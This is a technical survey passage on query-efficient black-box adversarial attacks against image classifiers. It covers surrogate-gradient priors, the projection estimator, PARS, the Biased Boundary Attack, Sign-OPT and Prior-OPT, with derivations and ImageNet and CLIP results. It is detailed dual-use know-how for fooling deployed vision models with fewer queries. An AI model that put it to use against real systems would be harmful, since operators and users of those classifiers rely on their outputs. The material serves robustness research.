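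They trained a network with about 1.8 million weights to classify MNIST digits. At each step, their method measured the loss along the previous estimate and 126 random directions, while ordinary evolutionary strategies used 128 random directions. With the Adam optimiser, their method brought the loss below 0.6 after 182 steps, compared with 433 for ordinary evolutionary strategies. With plain gradient descent, it took 295 steps, compared with 727. On three simulated robot tasks, the improvement was clear only for the simplest, balancing a pendulum.

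The MNIST task also showed a weakness that matters for attacks on noisy targets. When Meier and colleagues shuffled the measured values among the directions in 20% of the steps, training with the previous estimate became much worse, because one bad measurement was enough to discard the information from earlier steps. Using the last four update directions made training robust again. A surrogate gradient is less vulnerable to this problem because the attacker recomputes it at every step.

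### From the quality of an estimate to the speed of convergence

Cheng and colleagues connect quality with convergence through what they call greedy descent. Here f is a function to minimise, so an attacker would use the negative of the loss. Let w be the gradient estimate scaled to length 1. The method steps against w by a distance proportional to the slope along it:

x_{t+1} = x_t − (1/L̂)(w·∇f(x_t)) w.

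L̂ is the user's guess at L, the limit on how quickly the gradient changes, and must not be smaller than L.

The step length follows from a short calculation. If the slope along w is s, moving a distance η against w changes f by at most −ηs + Lη²/2. This is lowest at η = s/L, where f falls by at least s²/(2L). Since s² is the squared cosine of the estimate times ‖∇f‖², the guaranteed decrease is

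(squared cosine) × ‖∇f‖² / (2L).

If L̂ is larger than L, the same expression holds with L replaced by L′ = L̂/(2 − L/L̂), which is at most L̂.

For convex functions, Cheng and colleagues turn this into a bound on the whole run. Let R be the largest distance from the minimum to any point where f is no higher than at the start. If the expected squared cosine is at least a at every step, the expected gap between f(x_T) and the minimum is at most

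2L′R² / (a(T + 1)).

The number of steps in the bound is inversely proportional to the quality. If α stayed at 0.01 throughout, the projection estimator with 50 directions would need about 34% fewer steps than uniform sampling.

When the quality varies, the bound depends on the average of its reciprocal, so low-quality steps affect it heavily. Suppose half of the steps have a quality of 0.0025 and the other half 0.000186. The ordinary average is 0.0013, but the bound is the same as for a constant quality of 0.00035. If the quality were zero at any step, the bound would be infinite, although that step would only leave x unchanged. The projection estimator rules this out because its quality is always at least q/D, whereas an attack that returns v alone has no such minimum.

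If f is also strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least τ in every direction, the gap shrinks roughly like exp(−(τ/L′) × the sum of the qualities), so good steps make up for bad ones.

### PARS: adding acceleration

With greedy descent, the gap shrinks as 1/T. Accelerated random search (ARS), an earlier method for smooth convex functions, achieves a rate of 1/T² by keeping a second sequence of points that accumulates past estimates, much like momentum. Cheng and colleagues extend ARS to use a prior direction and call the result PARS.

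Simply putting the projection estimator into ARS invalidates the proof, because the second sequence needs an unbiased estimate, one that equals the true gradient on average. The projection contains the whole component along v but on average only a fraction q/(D − 1) of everything else. PARS therefore uses the measured slopes twice. The ordinary projection determines the greedy step, and the second sequence uses

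(v·∇f)v + ((D − 1)/q) Σᵢ (rᵢ·∇f)rᵢ,

which scales the random part up to its correct average length.

Removing the bias lowers the estimate's quality. For an image with 268,203 dimensions and 49 random directions, the random part is multiplied by about 5,500, so the component along v contributes very little. At α = 0.01, the unbiased estimate has a quality of 0.000183, which is no better than ignoring the surrogate, while the projection has a quality of 0.000283.

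For this reason, a weak surrogate speeds up PARS less than it speeds up greedy descent. The convergence bound of PARS depends on a parameter θ, which can be as large as

[α² + (q/(D − 1))(1 − α²)] / [L̂(α² + ((D − 1)/q)(1 − α²))],

and the number of steps is proportional to 1/√θ. In the example, the surrogate speeds up convergence by about 22%, compared with 52% for greedy descent. Even with a useless prior, the bound for PARS is no worse than the one for ARS.

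PARS also requires estimating α again, since θ depends on it. Cheng and colleagues get the estimate mostly from queries the method makes anyway. They estimate the squared gradient norm as (v·∇f)² plus (D − 1)/q times the sum of the squared random slopes. With 2,000 dimensions and 50 random directions, the second term has only a 0.00075 probability of being less than half its true value. But the method must set θ before it determines the point where it will measure the slopes, so the version they tested uses the norm from earlier steps, measures two additional slopes per step, and caps the estimate of α² at 0.6. They have no convergence proof for this version.

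### Tests on functions and on digits

The first tests used two convex functions and the non-convex Rosenbrock function, all standard test functions, with 256 variables each. To make the prior, Cheng and colleagues added a fixed vector of length 1 and a new random vector of length 1.5 to the normalised gradient. The prior's cosine with the true gradient is therefore about 0.49 when the three vectors are mutually perpendicular. Every method measured 11 slopes per step, and PARS measured two more.

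The prior considerably sped up both greedy descent and ARS, and PARS did better than a naive version that used the projection for both sequences. However, the conditions were much more favourable than in an attack on ImageNet. By the quality formula, a cosine of 0.49 in 256 dimensions gives an estimate about six times as good as one from 11 uniform directions. With a cosine of 0.01 in 268,203 dimensions and 50 directions, the prior improves the estimate by only about 50%.

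The attacks in the same paper use the direction of the previous move as the prior, instead of a surrogate. Cheng and colleagues made targeted attacks on 500 MNIST images, with an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 and 20 random directions per step. The table gives the median number of queries at three learning rates, 1/L̂, excluding the one query per step that checks whether the attack has succeeded.

| Method | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
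|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 777 | 1,596 | – |
| ARS | 735 | 1,386 | – |
| Projection estimator with the previous move | 484 | 572 | 704 |
| PARS with the previous move | 484 | 550 | 726 |

At a learning rate of 0.2, the previous move reduced the median by 38%. Halving the learning rate doubled the queries for RGF but added only 18% for the projection estimator. According to the theory, this is because a step of the ideal length may leave no slope along its direction, which makes the previous move useless as a prior. A shorter step leaves some slope, so the previous move becomes a better prior and helps make up for the slower progress.

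Acceleration made hardly any difference. A median of 484 queries is only about 22 steps, and Cheng and colleagues suggest this may be too few for acceleration to matter. They also note that ARS has no guaranteed advantage on non-convex functions.

The 2021 paper's experiments left out surrogate priors on the grounds that the 2019 paper had already shown a large benefit from them. But the 2019 attacks used biased sampling, which is a different estimator from projection, as noted in a footnote to the 2021 paper. The MNIST results therefore support projecting onto a prior direction in general, but they do not show how many queries the projection estimator would save over P-RGF with the same surrogate.

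The saving may be modest, since gradient averaging has nearly the same calculated quality as the projection estimator and took almost as many queries as P-RGF on ImageNet.

### Convexity and other limits of the theory

The analysis assumes the attacker can measure slopes exactly, so it does not account for the finite step σ, rounding or noise. It also does not determine how large α will be. Cheng and colleagues can bound α when the prior is the previous estimate, but they say doing so is usually challenging for other priors and leave it to future work.

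The guaranteed decrease per step requires only that the gradient changes gradually, not that the function is convex, as Cheng and colleagues remark in an appendix. If we add up these decreases over T steps and use the minimum quality of q/D, we find that the average of ‖∇f(x_t)‖² is at most 2L′D/(qT) times the initial gap. The search therefore approaches points where the gradient vanishes, even if the function is not convex. This deduction is not in their paper, and it is of limited use to an attacker because the gradient can also vanish at an image that the target classifies correctly. Many networks also have gradients that jump, and for them even the decrease per step is only approximate.

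Ryabchenko, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Adaptively Incorporating Directional Hints into Zeroth-Order Optimization*, take a different approach to functions that are not convex. They object that Guided ES and the method of Cheng and colleagues bias the search toward the surrogate, and that the existing convergence results cover only convex functions. Their own method, CV-ZOD, measures the projection m of the gradient onto the surrogate directions, estimates the remainder ∇f − m with a random direction u, and adds the two:

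m + [(f(x + σu) − f(x))/σ − m·u] u.

With Gaussian u, this is unbiased apart from a small smoothing error, and it becomes more accurate as m approaches the true gradient. The 2021 paper describes nearly the same estimator in an appendix as an alternative for PARS. What Ryabchenko and colleagues add is a convergence proof for functions that are not convex and a step length that adapts to the measured quality of the surrogate. For a single surrogate, the ideal step length is

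(1/L) min{1, 1/(D(1 − α²))}.

A perfect surrogate allows steps as long as in ordinary gradient descent, and a useless one reduces them by a factor of D. Under the formula, a weak surrogate helps very little. At a cosine of α = 0.01, the step can be 0.01% longer than without a surrogate, and a tenfold increase requires α of about 0.95. Requiring an unbiased estimator has the same drawback in PARS. Under greedy descent with one random direction, the projection estimator has 28 times the quality of uniform sampling at α = 0.01, and it converges despite its bias because every step still leads downhill.

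The surrogates in their experiments came from simplified simulations. The first task, with 8,192 variables, was to find the initial currents in a fluid that would carry a patch of dye into a given shape. The surrogate was a shorter run of the same simulation, and each method had 16 evaluations per step. Guided ES progressed quickly while the surrogate was well aligned, then stalled as alignment worsened. CV-ZOD kept improving and reached the lowest error over 20 runs. In the second task, finding low-energy shapes of three molecules, the surrogate stayed useful throughout, and CV-ZOD again did better than Guided ES. Adding past gradients of the same surrogate in the fluid task did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse, as the rule for additional surrogates predicts if successive gradients are nearly parallel. Their experiments did not include the projection estimator or attacks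 on classifiers.

*Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) analyses a method that learns the direction around which it samples. The method's expected alignment with the gradient rises to a high level and stays there, and a good prior direction lets it start at that level. The guarantee requires a step length of order δ²/L, where δ is at most the initial cosine, so starting from a surrogate with a cosine of 0.01 would require very small steps.

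### What remains of the case for λ*

If the attacker can measure slopes accurately, the projection estimator makes better use of the same queries, so there is no reason to calculate a mixing weight. But P-RGF saves most of its queries by returning v without sampling, while the projection estimator as described always makes all of its queries.

The greedy descent bound shows when random directions are worth their queries. The following comparison applies that bound but does not appear in either paper. Following v with its slope measured takes two queries and has a quality of α², or α²/2 per query. Adding q random directions raises the quality by (q/(D − 1))(1 − α²) and takes q more queries. Following v alone is better per query if

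α²/2 > (1 − α²)/(D − 1),

which simplifies to α² > 2/(D + 1), or about 2/D. The number q drops out. For an Inception-v3 image, the threshold is α ≈ 0.0027, far below the 0.0192 at which P-RGF with 50 directions stops sampling. At α = 0.01, v alone achieves 50 millionths per query, while the projection estimator with 49 random directions achieves 5.5.

This calculation favours v too much because it considers one step at a time. The cosine tends to fall as an attack proceeds, and on a curved loss each step along v reduces the slope in that direction. The bound also ignores the perturbation budget. An attack that keeps following the same weak v can use up that budget with little progress.

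A compromise is to measure v at every step and add only a few random directions. With five, the quality at α = 0.01 is 119 millionths, or 17 millionths per query, and it cannot fall below 19 millionths if the surrogate fails. An attacker could also switch between long and short steps according to α. The attacker would again have to estimate the gradient's length, but only to decide how many directions to query, not how to combine them.

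Weighting still helps only when the scores are noisy. In the earlier example, the true α is 0.01 and the noise halves P-RGF's estimate of it. At that noise level, the projection estimator with 49 random directions has a quality of about 95 millionths, compared with 57 for P-RGF and 100 for v alone. It does slightly worse than v alone because the slopes along the random directions are mostly noise, yet the estimator gives them full weight. Reducing the weight of the random part to about 28% of its usual value would raise the quality to 136 millionths. To calculate that weight, the attacker would have to know both α and the strength of the noise, but the formula for λ* includes only α.

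## When the target returns only a label: the Biased Boundary Attack and Prior-OPT

The projection estimator weights each direction by the slope of the target's loss along it. If the target returns only its predicted class, the attacker can't measure that loss. A small step from a correctly classified image almost never changes the label, whichever direction the attacker tries.

Attacks need many more queries when the target returns only a label. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) ran a label-only version of the NES attack against Inception-v3. Targeted attacks took a median of 2.48 million queries, compared with 11,550 when the target returned scores, and none succeeded in fewer than 276,000.

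Labels change at the decision boundary, the surface that separates the target's classes. Hard-label attacks therefore usually start from an image that the target already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified. The attacker always has an adversarial example, but at first it is far too different from the original. Researchers compare attacks by the distance from the original that they reach after a fixed number of queries, and count an attack as successful once this distance is below a threshold.

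### Searching for the shortest ray

The OPT attack turns this into an optimisation problem. Let θ be a direction from the original image x, and let R(θ) be the distance along θ at which the label first becomes wrong. The attacker looks for the θ with the smallest R(θ). Unlike the label, R usually changes gradually as θ turns, so the attacker can estimate its gradient.

Measuring R(θ) takes a binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval containing the boundary, using one query per halving. Shrinking an interval of length 10 to less than 0.0001 takes 17 queries. A finite difference along a single direction therefore takes 17 queries instead of one.

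Sign-OPT, a successor to OPT, uses a single query to find only the sign of the slope of R along a direction u, not its size. The attacker already knows R(θ). It turns the ray slightly to θ + σu and queries the image at distance R(θ) along the new ray. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer along the new ray than along the old one. If the label is still correct, the boundary is farther away.

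In a two-pixel example, the image is x = (0, 0) and the target's label changes where 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ reaches 2. The boundary is 3.33 away along θ = (1, 0). Turning the ray slightly toward the second pixel, to (1, 0.1), and going the same distance gives 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ = 2.26, so the label is wrong and the turn helps. Turning it the other way, to (1, −0.1), gives 1.72, and the label is still correct.

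With q random directions perpendicular to one another, Sign-OPT adds them up after reversing those with a negative sign. (The original version did not make them perpendicular.) Each direction then has a positive inner product with the true gradient, averaging about √(2/(πD)), and the sum has length √q. The expected squared cosine is

(1/D) (1 + (2/π)(q − 1)),

or roughly 64% of the q/D that exact slopes would give. For an Inception-v3 image and q = 200, the quality is 476 millionths, compared with 746 for exact slopes. But measuring 200 exact slopes would take 3,400 queries, so signs are a much better use of queries when all the directions are random.

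### The Biased Boundary Attack

Brunner and colleagues (ICCV 2019) use a surrogate without estimating the target's gradient. They build on the Boundary Attack, a random walk along the decision boundary. In a targeted attack, the walk starts from an image of the wanted class. At each step, the attacker draws a random direction, removes its component along the line to the original image, and moves a short distance in the direction that remains. The attacker then moves slightly closer to the original image and queries the target with the result. If the target still assigns the wanted class, the attacker keeps the new image. Otherwise, the attacker tries another direction.

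The Biased Boundary Attack changes the sideways direction. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, after first moving a little toward the original so that the gradient comes from the non-adversarial side of the boundary. Removing the component along the line to the original and scaling to length 1 gives a vector p. If r is the random sideways direction, also of length 1, the new proposal points along

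(1 − w) r + w p,

where w is a strength that the attacker sets in advance. At w = 0 this is the original Boundary Attack, and at w = 1 the sideways step is equivalent to a PGD step on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues recommend a w of at most 0.5, with higher values for surrogates that transfer well.

In high dimensions r and p are almost perpendicular, so the mixing weight is about λ = w²/(w² + (1 − w)²). It is 0.5 at w = 0.5 and about 0.16 at w = 0.3, both far above the λ* of 0.013 that P-RGF would use with scores, 50 directions and α = 0.01. However, P-RGF averages its directions, while the Boundary Attack tests one proposal at a time and keeps or discards it. So a large weight is sensible if the surrogate is better than a random direction, as in the single-query case of P-RGF.

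### What happens when the surrogate misleads

A rejected proposal wastes a query but leaves the current image unchanged. Brunner and colleagues therefore expect a poor surrogate to slow the attack, whereas it would make a pure transfer attack fail completely. Every proposal still has a random part, so the attacker can eventually find any sideways direction.

The slowdown can be severe if the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way. If we assume a flat boundary and ignore the small move toward the original, the target accepts a proposal whenever it has a positive component along the target's true gradient. If α = 0, half of the proposals still pass, but at w = 0.5 each makes about 29% less progress than an unbiased one. If α = −0.005, only about 0.5% of proposals pass at w = 0.5, compared with about 13% at w = 0.3. P-RGF does not have this problem as long as it samples directions.

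Brunner and colleagues tested targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target class and a limit of 15,000 queries. The surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2, and an attack succeeded if the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89. They also tested two other biases, one that replaces the random directions with smooth, low-frequency noise and one that uses a mask to concentrate changes where the current image differs most from the original. The table gives the success rates.

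| Other biases | Without surrogate | With surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 38% |
| Low-frequency noise | 57% | 60% |
| Mask | 44% | 49% |
| Both | 80% | 85% |

The surrogate added three to five percentage points in every row, much less than low-frequency noise did. When combined with both other biases, it did not help consistently. After 10,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 69% of images with the surrogate and 72% without it. On one of the three example images, the surrogate bias alone seemed to make the attack worse. Still, the method got some benefit from a surrogate with which a PGD transfer attack succeeded on only 9% of images.

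The effect was much larger in a 2018 competition at the NeurIPS conference, where the attack placed second among targeted attacks. It was allowed 1,000 queries per image against five robust classifiers of 64 × 64 pixel images. Low-frequency noise lowered the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients with w = 0.5 lowered it to 9.5. Brunner and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger because the surrogates were better, since they used two networks, one trained on adversarial examples. The targets, image size and query limit also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of surrogate quality.

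### A surrogate gradient for the ray distance

*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* introduces Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT, which use surrogate models in ray search. Unlike the Biased Boundary Attack, they don't need a preset strength for the bias toward the surrogate's gradient. Chen Ma's co-authors on the paper include Shuyu Cheng, the first author of the 2021 analysis of the projection estimator.

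The attacker needs the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, R̂(θ). Backpropagation cannot provide it directly because R̂ comes out of a binary search. Ma and colleagues use the surrogate's margin instead. Let h(θ, t) be the surrogate's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class, at distance t along the ray θ. At the surrogate's boundary the margin is zero, so h(θ, R̂(θ)) = 0 for every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

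∇R̂(θ) = −∇_θ h / (∂h/∂t), evaluated at t = R̂(θ).

The margin falls as the ray crosses the boundary, so ∂h/∂t is negative and ∇R̂ points in the same direction as ∇_θ h. The attacker finds R̂(θ) by binary search on the surrogate, keeps that distance fixed, and backpropagates through h to get ∇_θ h. Scaling this gradient to length 1 gives the transfer gradient v. These steps require no queries to the target.

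If the surrogate had the same boundary as the two-pixel example, ∇_θ h would be (0, −2.67) and ∂h/∂t would be −0.6. The formula then gives ∇R̂ = (0, −4.44), so turning toward the second pixel shortens the ray, which matches the result found with queries.

Targeted attacks need an extra step, because the ray may lead to the wanted class in the target model but to a different class in the surrogate. In that case, the attacker goes slightly past the target model's boundary along the ray, takes the label the surrogate predicts there, and computes v for that class. If the surrogate still predicts the correct class at that point, the attacker uses the first other class it predicts along the ray.

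### Measuring the surrogate direction precisely and the rest by sign

Prior-Sign-OPT adds v to the random directions of Sign-OPT. It uses one query to determine v's sign and gives v the same weight as every other direction. With 200 directions, v makes up 1/200 of the estimate's squared length. Even with a perfect surrogate, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore only 1/√200, or about 0.07.

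Equal weights work reasonably well for random directions, whose cosines with the true gradient are all of similar size. The cosine of v may be many times larger, or close to zero, and the sign does not distinguish between the two. Prior-OPT therefore measures v more precisely:

1. Draw q − 1 random directions, perpendicular to v and to one another.
2. Find the sign of the slope along each with one query.
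3. Add up the directions with their signs and scale the sum to length 1, which gives z.
4. Measure R along θ + σv and θ + σz by binary search.
5. Return ĝ = ((R(θ + σv) − R(θ))/σ) v + ((R(θ + σz) − R(θ))/σ) z.

The attacker then turns the ray against ĝ, using a line search to find the best step length. The estimate ĝ is the projection of the true gradient onto the plane spanned by v and z, so the attacker does not need to know α, just as with the projection estimator.

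Because v and z are perpendicular, the squared cosine of ĝ is the sum of theirs. The first is α², and the second follows from the Sign-OPT formula in the D − 1 remaining dimensions. Ma and colleagues thus obtain an expected squared cosine of

α² + (1/(D − 1)) (1 + (2/π)(q − 2)) (1 − α²).

The analysis gives only lower and upper bounds for the expected cosine itself, but the bounds are very close. For α = 0.01, q = 200 and an Inception-v3 image, they are 0.02392 and 0.02395.

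With k surrogates, the attacker makes their gradients perpendicular to one another and measures each by binary search. If αᵢ is the cosine of the i-th resulting direction with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine is

Σαᵢ² + (1/(D − k)) (1 + (2/π)(q − k − 1)) (1 − Σαᵢ²).

In Prior-Sign-OPT, the expected cosine is approximately (1/√q) [Σ|αᵢ| + (q − k) √(2/(πD)) √(1 − Σαᵢ²)], so each surrogate's cosine contributes only 1/√q of its value.

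### What the precision costs

With one surrogate and q = 200, Prior-OPT uses 199 queries for signs and 17 for each of two binary searches, or 233 in total. The table shows the typical cosine (the square root of the expected squared cosine) that each method would achieve with 233 queries and D = 268,203. These values come from the formulas of Ma and colleagues, but their paper does not compare the methods at equal query counts.

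| α | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0235 | 0.0234 | 0.0218 |
| 0.005 | 0.0235 | 0.0238 | 0.0223 |
| 0.010 | 0.0235 | 0.0241 | 0.0240 |
| 0.020 | 0.0235 | 0.0247 | 0.0296 |
| 0.050 | 0.0235 | 0.0267 | 0.0545 |

At α = 0.05, the 34 queries for the two binary searches more than double the cosine. Sign-OPT would need about 1,250 queries to reach the same value. At α = 0.005, the attacker would do better to use the 34 queries to test more random directions.

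Ma and colleagues conclude that Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT if Σαᵢ² is above about 2k/(πD), which for one surrogate means α > 0.0015. This condition compares the methods at the same number of directions and leaves out the binary searches. At the same number of queries, the α threshold in this example rises to about 0.009. Prior-OPT overtakes Prior-Sign-OPT at an α of about 0.0104.

Each additional surrogate also requires its own binary search, which is worthwhile only if the surrogate's cosine is at least about 0.0064 after removing its overlap with the others. When the target returns scores, measuring a slope takes one query, so a cosine of 0.0019 is enough.

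### Results on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues compared their methods with 11 other hard-label attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and eight targets. They used 200 directions per estimate and allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks. The table gives the mean final ℓ2 distance and the share of images with a distance below √(0.001·D), which is 12.27 for these targets. ViT and Swin are transformers, and the surrogate is ResNet-50 unless the table lists another. SQBA is the attack from *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*.

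| Attack | ResNet-101 | SENet-154 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT (no surrogate) | 4.75, 95.9% | 5.11, 93.5% | 4.57, 98.3% | 9.90, 74.7% |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 7.30, 86.9% | 8.98, 76.9% | 9.57, 74.0% | 14.08, 59.9% |
| SQBA | 3.56, 98.9% | 4.33, 97.9% | 5.20, 95.7% | 7.56, 83.2% |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 3.02, 99.4% | 4.22, 96.7% | 4.85, 97.4% | 9.25, 75.7% |
| Prior-OPT | 2.16, 100.0% | 3.39, 98.9% | 5.20, 97.3% | 9.63, 73.0% |
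| Prior-OPT, ConViT | – | – | 3.75, 99.2% | 5.56, 91.8% |
| Prior-OPT, both surrogates | – | – | 3.61, 99.2% | 4.90, 94.5% |

On the two convolutional targets, Prior-OPT reached the smallest distances. The Biased Boundary Attack finished last, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. It ran with w = 0.3 and without low-frequency noise or the mask, which had helped it far more than the surrogate had in the original tests. It was also ahead of Sign-OPT early on, with a mean distance of 11.8 on ResNet-101 after 2,000 queries, compared with 21.2 for Sign-OPT.

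Prior-OPT, with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, succeeded against Inception-v4 on 17.8% of images within 1,000 queries, 63.4% within 2,000 and 99.1% within 10,000. Under the same distance threshold, the score-based P-RGF took a median of 320 queries against Inception-v3. The targets and surrogates differ, but an attacker without scores evidently needs several times as many queries.

Much of the early success of these attacks depends on where they start. The untargeted attacker can start in the best of 100 random directions or in a direction found by running PGD on the surrogate. On ResNet-101, the PGD start raised the success rate after 1,000 queries from 42.0% to 94.6% for Prior-OPT and from 47.6% to 89.8% for the Biased Boundary Attack. By 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT did about equally well with either start.

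On CIFAR-10, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT did best, and Ma and colleagues leave improving their results there to future work.

### Weak surrogates and several surrogates

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, worked poorly as a surrogate for attacking the transformer ViT. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT's mean distance was 22.7, still lower than Sign-OPT's 25.3. By 5,000 queries it was slightly higher than Sign-OPT's, and it finished at 5.20 compared with 4.57. This fits the calculation above if α is lower late in the search, as Cheng and colleagues found in score-based attacks. With the transformer ConViT as the surrogate, the final distance fell to 3.75, so the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice between Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT.

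Adding surrogates helped most when the first one was weak. On Swin, Prior-OPT's mean distance was 9.63 with ResNet-50 alone and fell to 4.90, 3.69, 2.85 and 2.58 as Ma and co-authors added four transformers one at a time. Most of the first drop came from the first transformer, ConViT, which gave 5.56 without ResNet-50. On ResNet-101, where ResNet-50 already worked well, the distance fell from 2.16 to 1.60 with four surrogates and did not improve with a fifth.

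Surrogates also helped against CLIP, which was trained on image-text pairs and classifies an image by comparing it with descriptions of the classes. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, while Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 89.8% with five surrogates, although all five were trained on labelled ImageNet photos. The test used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly.

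Ma and colleagues also removed the random directions from Prior-OPT, which confines the search to the surrogate gradients, as in the Subspace Attack without dropout. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, this version with only ResNet-50 as a surrogate stalled at a mean distance of 53.4 and succeeded on 2.3% of images after 20,000 queries. Adding ConViT as a second surrogate raised the success rate to 12.7%. Sign-OPT, which uses only random directions, reached a mean distance of 13.2 and succeeded on 61.2% of images.

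### Where precise measurement does not pay

In targeted attacks, Prior-OPT led at first but later lost its lead. With ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, its mean distance on GC ViT after 5,000 queries was 23.2, compared with 25.1 for Prior-Sign-OPT and 28.2 for Sign-OPT. After 20,000 queries, Prior-Sign-OPT led with 11.4, followed by Prior-OPT with 12.7 and Sign-OPT with 13.2. On ViT, Prior-OPT finished at 12.7, behind Sign-OPT at 8.3 and Prior-Sign-OPT at 7.5.

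Ma and colleagues attribute this to small values of α, for which the binary searches do not justify the queries they use. That explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it on ViT, because even a useless surrogate lowers the cosine by only about 8% in the calculation above. Prior-OPT also gives v more influence, so errors that persist from step to step may hurt its performance more, as they may in gradient averaging. Small errors in the measured distances may also contribute, because Prior-OPT uses the size of a difference, while Prior-Sign-OPT uses only its sign.

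The pattern was similar for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ViT. After 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT with two surrogates had a mean ℓ∞ distance of 0.217, compared with 0.302 for Sign-OPT. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT's distance was 0.106 and Sign-OPT's was 0.064. An attacker could start with Prior-OPT and switch to sign-based estimates once the measured slope along v becomes small, though Ma and colleagues did not test this.

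### Ray search since Prior-OPT

More recent work has also tried to make the search itself more efficient. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) aims to make ray search converge faster. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that attacks that try to recover a gradient struggle in high dimensions, especially under the ℓ∞ norm, and that this difficulty motivated discrete searches.

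RayS (2020) is one such search. Each of its directions assigns a plus or minus sign to every pixel value. The attacker flips the signs in a block of pixels and keeps the change if it shortens the ray, without estimating a gradient. RayS works only for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026) uses the same kind of direction for targeted attacks and takes its outside information from images of the target class instead of a surrogate model. This suits an attacker who has example images but no classifier with similar gradients.
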